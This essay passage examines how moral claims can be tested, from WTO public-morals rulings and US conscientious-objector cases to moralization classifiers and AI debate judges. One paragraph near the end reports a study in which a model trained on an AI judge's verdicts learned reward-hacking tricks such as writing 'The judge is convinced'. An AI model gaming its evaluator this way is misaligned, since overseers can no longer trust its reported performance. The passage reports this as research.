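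The line between moral and economic norms is the hardest part of the ruling to keep free of moral judgment. The panel held that public morals are about right and wrong according to moral principles, as opposed to principles tied solely to economic values, but it declined to say which values belong on which side. It also treated concerns as non-moral if American documents called them economic or security concerns. Such labels are a poor guide, since an official who calls a famine a "food security issue" hasn't denied that it is a moral one. Suppose a baker goes bankrupt because the state pays his rival to sell bread below cost. The baker will say he was cheated. Anyone who answers that his complaint is purely economic has taken a position on whether he was wronged, and can't prove it correct by citing American statutes.

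The panel came closest to a moral ruling where it relied on that line. It held only that the United States, which had the burden of proof, hadn't established the norm it claimed. It did not hold that China had competed fairly or that unfair competition is harmless. Forced labour and theft were easier because China accepted the norms against them, so nobody needed to decide what makes those norms moral.

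### Too broad or too empirical

Other critics complain that panels accept almost anything as a public moral. In 2017 Brazil defended tax breaks for makers of digital television equipment by arguing that the breaks would bridge the "digital divide" and promote social inclusion. The panel deferred to Brazil and accepted this as a matter of public morals. *The Scope of Public Morals in GATT Article XX(a)* (2017) asks whether almost any policy could then qualify. Du (2018), in *How to Define "Public Morals" in WTO Law?*, says the panel set an "exceedingly low threshold" and warns of a slippery slope.

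On the other hand, the trade lawyer Brendan McGivern described the exception as very narrow after the Colombian case, because no measure that otherwise broke GATT had ultimately been upheld under it. The two complaints are compatible, because panels had readily accepted governments' claims at the first step and then rejected their defences on necessity or under the opening clause, as also happened to Brazil. This approach helps a neutral judge, because if nearly any value counts as a public moral, the panel seldom has to say which values are moral and can spend its time on whether the measure works and whom it discriminates against. The panel in DS623 examined the first step more strictly, so it had to say more about what morality is.

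Herwig (2015), in *Too much Zeal on Seals?*, objects instead that the definition is too empirical. If public morals are whatever standards a community maintains, a prejudice can qualify. Suppose most people in a country think it wrong to touch anything made by a despised minority. A ban on importing the minority's pottery would then count as protecting public morals. But a moral reason that most people ignore, such as the case against slavery in Britain in 1770, would get no protection.

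A panel could avoid both results by asking which moral standards are justified. But governments would then have to let three trade specialists decide whether their people's moral beliefs were correct, and the circularity argument would apply in full. The empirical definition is flawed as an account of morality, but it may be the best one such a panel can use.

### Conscientious objectors

American courts faced a similar choice over the military draft. The law exempted men who opposed taking part in "war in any form" because of their religious training and belief. It did not exempt men whose objection rested on political, sociological or philosophical views or on "a merely personal moral code".

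Daniel Seeger told his draft board that he preferred to leave open whether God exists, and that he had a religious faith in a purely ethical creed. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. It asked whether his sincere belief held a place in his life parallel to that of belief in God in the lives of people who clearly qualified for exemption. The Court said that judges and draft boards may not reject a belief because they find it incomprehensible. They may decide whether it is "truly held", which is a question of fact, but not whether it is true.

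Elliott Welsh went further and crossed out the reference to religious training on his form. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), four justices held that the exemption still covered him, and a fifth voted for him on other grounds. The four said the exemption left out men whose beliefs weren't deeply held and men whose objection rested solely on "policy, pragmatism, or expediency". This is close to the distinction between moral and practical objections, but the word "solely" allows an objector to have both. Welsh had also written that the military wastes human and material resources, and the four justices didn't think this undermined his moral objection. By the same reasoning, the statistician could tell the council that the program wastes good candidates without giving up her claim that it is unfair.

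*Gillette v. United States* (1971) showed that a sincere moral objection can still fail in court. Guy Gillette was willing to fight in defence of the country but believed that the Vietnam War was unjust. Louis Negre, a Catholic whose case the Court decided at the same time, believed that his religion required him to tell just wars from unjust ones. The Court did not treat either man as insincere, but it ruled against both because the exemption from military service covered only people who opposed all war.

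The Court also gave a practical reason for that limit. Objections to a particular war take countless forms, mix easily with politics, and can change with events. Draft boards would have found it hard to sort them fairly, and the Court worried that exemptions would go to men who were more articulate, better educated or better advised. But opposing every war isn't a better moral position than opposing only unjust ones. Many philosophers and most churches have held that the second position is better. The limit made decisions more manageable by excluding some people whose objections were just as serious as a pacifist's.

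Sincerity works better as a test for a draft board than for a trade panel. The board is judging one man, and it can question him, read his letters and ask his teachers when he first expressed his views on killing. A trade panel is judging a law, and the hundreds of legislators who voted for it may have had different reasons. Accepting a moral claim also affects other people more in a trade case. Excusing Seeger from combat didn't commit the Court to pacifism or prevent other men from fighting, whereas a trade measure imposes one country's morality on exporters in another.

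### Four tests and their failures

The cases supply four tests of a moral claim. A judge can ask whether the speaker believes it, whether he acts on it elsewhere, whether the measure is designed as one would expect if it served the moral aim, and whether it would help at all to achieve that aim. Any of these tests can expose a pretext, but none can establish whether the moral claim is right.

Suppose a carpet manufacturer who cares nothing for children persuades his government to ban carpets woven by child labourers abroad, so that he can charge more for his own. Although he is insincere, it may still be wrong to sell those carpets, and the ban may get some of the children away from the looms.

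A country's moral objection can be right even if the country doesn't hold itself to the same standard. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution allows involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime, and many American prisoners must work for little or no pay. China could fairly point this out when the US objects to forced labour in Xinjiang, but it wouldn't make that forced labour acceptable.

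New moral concerns also do badly on this test, since nobody has had time to act on them. Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations until 1807. Within a few years it was pressing other countries to give up the trade, while keeping slavery in its own colonies. Many people in France, Spain and Portugal suspected that the British wanted to ruin their competitors. Their suspicion was reasonable, but the British were right that the trade should end. A judge does better to ask whether a speaker can explain the inconsistency, such as by a recent change of mind, and whether he is now willing to apply the principle to himself.

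In DS623 the panel reasoned that a government with a moral objection to Chinese steel wouldn't keep rewarding projects that used it. But reformers often have to leave most of a bad practice in place. In 1788 Parliament passed Sir William Dolben's act, which limited how many captives a slave ship could carry for its size and promised bonuses to captains and surgeons on ships where few captives died. The act left the trade legal and even paid some of the people who carried it on. Dolben had visited a slave ship in the Thames and wanted to reduce the suffering he saw there, but he didn't have the votes to abolish the trade.

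A cynical lobby with good legal advice can design the opposite kind of measure. If American steelmakers had wanted a bonus that would survive review by a trade panel, they might have checked that few foreign mills could get an independent labour audit in time, then asked Congress to reserve the bonus for steel from mills that had passed one. That measure would look much more moral than the real one, though the steelmakers would want it for the same reasons.

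**The link between means and end.** The 2020 panel asked what the tariffs contributed to the moral aim. A measure can fail this test and still have a moral reason behind it, because people sometimes have reason not to take part in a wrong even when refusing won't prevent it. A woman who gave up West Indian sugar in 1791 may have saved nobody, contrary to William Fox's calculations, and still have been right to refuse it. The result also depends on how the end is described. Part of the European concern about seals was that people didn't want to take part, as buyers, in a market for cruelly killed animals. A ban achieves that end almost by definition. If the end is that fewer seals die in pain, someone has to count the seals to find out whether the ban achieves it.

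When a government fails one of these tests, it loses an exception from rules it had agreed to, and the panel doesn't have to say whether the government's moral concern was sound. The United States lost DS623, but Americans still have reason to worry about who makes their solar panels. The council chair has no such rules to rely on, so she still has to decide whether to buy the program, however badly the vendor does on the four tests.

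Passing all the tests would not show that a moral claim is true, either. A government might sincerely believe that adult men must never wear shorts, have always forbidden its own citizens to wear them, and ban imports of men's shorts from every country alike. If the ban worked and no milder measure would work as well, a trade panel could find no fault with it, even though there is nothing wrong with men wearing shorts.

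## What classifiers and AI judges can detect

The WTO panel took nearly two years to test a single moral claim. A website that receives thousands of comments a day needs a faster method and may want a text classifier. The council could also have two AI systems debate the hiring program before an AI judge. People still have to decide what the classifier or judge should detect and supply the examples or definitions it works from.

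### The Moralization Corpus

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collects 11,503 short German passages from parliamentary debates, letters to the editor, court reports, Wikipedia discussions and other texts. It counts a passage as a moralization if it contains a moral value, a demand and an argumentative link between the two. A passage saying that we should stop eating meat because animals suffer has all three. The demand can also be implied, so a complaint that women earn less than men although the constitution promises equality counts as a demand for equal pay. A sentence reporting that researchers have gathered data on child poverty doesn't count, because it contains no demand.

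Becker and colleagues say they do not aim to assess moralizations as "good" or "bad", so their label doesn't mark manipulation. If the statistician said, "This program is unfair to women, so we should reject it," she would be moralizing by their definition, and so would the vendor when he talks about conscience. A website that deleted every comment with this label would delete both their comments.

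Two annotators with a background in linguistics judged each passage separately, and an expert settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good for such a task, but when three experts rechecked the test-set passages that the annotators had labeled neutral, they found 278 more moralizations, roughly two in five of the final total for that set.

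Five people and five language models also labelled the same 150 passages, following the same detailed instructions. Two students who had worked on the project for a few months marked 23 to 24% of the passages as moralizing. Three experts marked 38% on average, and the models 59%. Becker and colleagues suggest that people detect more as they gain experience with the project, because its definition of moralizing is broader than the everyday one. So if the council asked what share of its public comments moralize, the answer could be about a quarter or well over half, depending on who labelled them.

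The researchers tried seven prompts each on Llama 4 Scout, Cohere's Command A, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Command A did best. It agreed with the corpus labels on 55% of the test passages when given only a minimal instruction, and on 80% when given a full version of the annotation manual and told to explain its answers. Companies have since released much stronger models, so 80% is not an upper limit. Training a model on the corpus, which Becker and colleagues had not yet done, might also help. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski (2025) found that specially trained classifiers were better than prompted language models at detecting which moral values a text appeals to. But where students and experts disagree about a passage, even a better model can match only one group's label.

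Across all combinations of model and prompt, Becker and colleagues found 729 cases in which a model flagged a passage that people had labelled neutral, and 85 in which it missed a moralization. Many of the false alarms came from moral words used neutrally, as when a history book describes the horrors of the world wars. In others, the passage was too short to interpret, or either label would have been reasonable. On 12 of the 150 passages, at least 80% of the people gave one answer and at least 80% of the model runs gave the other. Ten of these passages were borderline. When models missed a moralization, it was usually because they missed the demand, which was implied in 43 of 51 such cases.

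These errors would put people who name a wrong plainly at a disadvantage compared with people who hint at one. A program that made them might flag a historian who describes the slave trade to the council but miss a columnist who describes a town full of shut-out women and lets readers draw the conclusion.

The statistician's two rejection rates are an even harder case. Becker and colleagues found their passages by searching for about 3,000 words that often indicate morality, such as "freedom" and "guilt". A passage that made its moral point with figures alone would have entered the corpus only if it happened to contain one of those words. We can therefore learn little from their results about whether a model would notice that the statistician was moralizing.

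### Who supplied the labels?

Other classifiers detect outrage or persuasion techniques. William Brady and colleagues trained one to recognize moral outrage in tweets for a 2021 study. It classifies what a post expresses, so angry posts about a real atrocity and an invented one can get the same label. In 2019, Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues published a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked 18 propaganda techniques, including loaded language and appeals to fear. These techniques can also appear in a text whose moral claim is right, such as an abolitionist sermon.

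Detectors of manipulation seem closer to what the council wants, because "manipulative" is already a criticism. The dataset *MentalManip* (2024) contains 4,000 fictional dialogues, which *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024) describes as derived from film scripts. Seventeen college students judged whether the dialogues contained elements of manipulation. Their agreement was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the same scale for more than two annotators. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students labelled each dialogue and the majority label was used; their agreement was 0.429.

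The students who labelled data for *SELF-PERCEPT* found manipulation through anger or shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A classifier trained on their labels might flag the vendor when he asks what sort of father would vote yes, but miss his pretence of having no interest in the contract. It might also flag a clerk's daughter who shames a councillor into reading the figures. Some theories of manipulation require the labeller to know whether the shame is deserved, which can't be determined from the words alone.

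*Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) tested GPT-4o on the *MentalManip* dialogues about which all three reviewers had agreed. Given no examples, GPT-4o caught 95% of the manipulative dialogues, and 74% of the dialogues it flagged were manipulative. Together with its overall accuracy, also 74%, these figures imply that about 69% of the dialogues were manipulative and that GPT-4o flagged about 73% of the harmless ones. Most of its flags were correct only because manipulation was so common in the sample. The test also left out the dialogues on which the reviewers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

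### When most appeals are honest

In an invented example, a council's website receives 1,000 moral appeals, of which 100 are manipulative. A detector catches 80% of the manipulative appeals (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of the others (its specificity). It flags 80 of the 100 manipulative appeals and 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 flagged appeals, or 31%, are manipulative.

A detector with GPT-4o's error rates would do much worse. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag about 650 honest appeals, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. With its sensitivity still at 80%, the first detector would have to leave more than 91% of honest appeals unflagged before most of its flags were correct.

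All this assumes that somebody knows which 100 appeals are manipulative. Suppose two groups of annotators read all 1,000 and each marks 100 as manipulative, but only 60 appeals are marked by both. Their kappa would be about 0.56, between the figures for *SELF-PERCEPT* and *MentalManip*. The detector, trained on the first group's labels, flags 80% of the appeals that group marked and 20% of the rest, regardless of how the second group labeled them.

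| An appeal counts as manipulative if | Manipulative appeals | Correct flags | Share of the 260 flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first group marked it | 100 | 80 | 31% |
| the second group marked it | 100 | 56 | 22% |
| both groups marked it | 60 | 48 | 18% |
| either group marked it | 140 | 88 | 34% |

The detector flags the same 260 appeals in every row. Its accuracy changes from row to row because the standard changes, and gathering more appeals would not show which standard is right.

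Annotators' disagreements about moral texts don't seem to come mainly from carelessness, so taking a majority can't be relied on to cancel them out. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) presents a program that learns each annotator's habits in classifying moral texts, and concludes that the disagreement follows patterns a model can learn, so it isn't just noise. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read the same 100 dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about what would be best for the person described (a kappa of 0.92), but much less about which action was preferable (0.32 to 0.36). They could evidently follow the stories and apply a label consistently, but they differed when asked for a moral judgment.

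A majority label therefore favours the moral views common among the labellers. If most of them think an unintended gap wrongs nobody, they will find an appeal to guilt over such a gap excessive, and the program will learn to flag it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats its majority labels as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". A website could do the same by reporting that six in ten readers found an appeal manipulative, rather than that it is manipulative. The chair could then ask those readers what they objected to.

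### Debates with an answer key

An AI judge has more information than a classifier because it reads an argument from each side. Several experiments suggest that AI debate can help people assess contested factual claims.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, then did so again after an exchange with GPT-4o. In some sessions two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In others a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, a correct answer changed to a wrong one in 22.9%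 of sessions with the single adviser and 8.6% of debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Individual people's accuracy on a question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate about it. Again, a single adviser didn't help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models had less room to improve than the people did because they already answered most questions correctly.

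Carro and colleagues also let AI judges deliberate in panels. When a panel's members were all alike, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. If the same holds for moral questions, a panel of similar judges would tend to reject a correct but unpopular moral claim, such as an early abolitionist's.

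In all these experiments, the researchers could look up the right answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also restricts its test to subjects where someone can verify the answers. So the evidence supports using debate to find out how many qualified women the clerks reject, which is valuable because people's moral verdicts can distort their beliefs about such facts. The evidence doesn't show that debate would bring anyone closer to the truth about whether an unintended gap wrongs the women.

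### Judges without an answer key

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied AI judges on questions without agreed answers. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates, each writing arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, and chance decided which of an advocate's arguments a judge saw. If the judges had considered only the merits of the cases, each advocate would have won about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

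This may be reasonable, since a judge ought to respond to a better argument, but it is hard to say which arguments were better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last.

The effect of speaking order is easier to assess, because speaking first shouldn't help a party win. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The judge at 58% was GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting, which had also seemed the hardest to persuade. It probably resisted the better advocates because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. A council that chose an AI judge because it was hard to persuade might therefore get one whose verdicts were close to random.

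People are sensitive to order and style as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, either the side accusing the real culprit or the side accusing an innocent suspect used a slanted style, such as jargon, padding, fallacies or heavy reliance on a first impression. On average the slant moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study included only slanted debates that had changed at least one AI judge's decision, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Speaking order mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

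None of those four styles was a moral accusation like the vendor's. The closest evidence on how AI judges respond to moral wording is *Deontological Keyword Bias*, in which Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words such as "must" or "ought to" to descriptions of everyday situations that involve no obligation. Language models then judged more than 90% of the situations to be obligations. The models may have taken the writer's word for it, which is somewhat defensible because "must" does assert an obligation. But a judge who takes a debater's word for an obligation concedes the point in dispute, so the vendor would only have to say that the council must reject the program.

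*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that keep a moral conflict the same but change how someone narrates it and how the researchers ask for a verdict. The way of asking affected the verdict, and often whether the model blamed the narrator. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), AI judges also tend to turn hedged answers and abstentions into verdicts for one side. This would be a serious fault in the council's case, where "I don't know whether an unintended gap wrongs anyone" may be the most accurate answer, and recording it as "no" would amount to a ruling against the statistician.

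However, emotional appeals don't reliably help the speaker. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had AI models play jurors who read emotional statements from defendants. The statements could help or hurt the defendant, and the simulated jurors' early impressions, politics and sense of affinity affected their decisions. A vendor who appeals to guilt might therefore lose votes.

He might do better to supply more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. In a study with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers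 at getting people to donate to Save the Children. If two equally fast systems debate, neither has this advantage, but there may be more to say for one side. There are many small practical reasons to buy a hiring program and perhaps one large moral reason not to, so a judge who counts points will favour buying it.

### What a judge could do about it

A judge could start by separating the factual premises from the moral ones. It can check whether "the clerks reject 51 of every 100 qualified women", but it has to decide whether "unequal chances are wrong even if nobody intended them". Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that this step helps. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But nobody had told them to cite it, and careful readers may be more likely both to mention evidence and to get the answer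 right. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence and the logic.

The main danger is that the judge misses a moral premise because it sounds practical. "We should buy the cheapest program that works" assumes that the savings outweigh any unfairness. If the judge classifies this assumption as factual, the budget officer benefits from a moral claim he hasn't had to defend. The opposite mistake helps the vendor. If the judge classifies "this program is a disgrace" as purely moral, it misses that the claim also depends on figures he hasn't given.

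Someone could also restate both sides' claims in neutral words before the judge reads them, which would remove "must", "disgrace" and the remark about conscience. But if retelling a conflict can change a model's verdict, whoever retells it can influence the outcome. Changing "rejects 60 of every 100 qualified women" to "shows some variance across segments" favours people who want the stakes ignored, while keeping every charge of cruelty favours those who exaggerate. A judge could guard against both by deciding once on the original speeches and once on the restatement, then looking closely at any case where the verdicts differ. Park and colleagues propose countering the effect of "must" by giving the model worked examples and asking it to reason before answering.

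Researchers have tested swapping the order of the sides more directly than they have tested either of these steps. Suttle and Lillis used swapping to find unstable verdicts, and Carro and colleagues presented their debates in both orders so that neither answer would benefit from its position. Swapping can show that a verdict depended on who spoke first, but it doesn't provide a better verdict. If the chair treats a reversed verdict as a tie, and a tie means that nothing changes, the clerks stay, so the error favours whichever option needs no vote.

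Reversing the order also leaves the wording unchanged, so a judge who believes anyone who says "must" will do so in either order. To detect this, an experimenter would have to swap the wording, as Liu and colleagues did when they gave the slanted style to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others. She could give the moral language first to the debater who opposes the program and then to the one who supports it, keeping the facts the same. If the verdict follows the language, the judge has made a mistake on any view of hiring, so the experimenter wouldn't have to know which option was fairer.

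Finally, the judge could let each debater challenge the other's framing. Liu and colleagues didn't test this. They added the slant without changing the opponent's speeches, so the opponent couldn't object to it. Their results suggest that an objection might help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Perhaps noticing the slant made them discount it, or people who already disbelieved a speaker were quicker to find fault with the style.

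*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts, gives a further reason to allow replies. A model that argued without an opponent learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". With a weakened judge, giving the first debater a second turn to answer its opponent raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no second turn. But these problems had correct answers, and a reply that exposes a calculation error is easier to assess than one that calls an argument moralistic.

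A debater can easily object, "That is mere moralizing," and the objection may itself be a slanted framing. Forbidding it favors whoever moralizes first, but allowing it without support favors whoever wants the stakes ignored. The judge could require the objector to name a specific fault that she can check against the clerks' records, such as a wrong figure or an alternative with the same gap. If the objector says only that a gap of nine women in a hundred doesn't matter very much, the judge has to decide for herself how much it matters.
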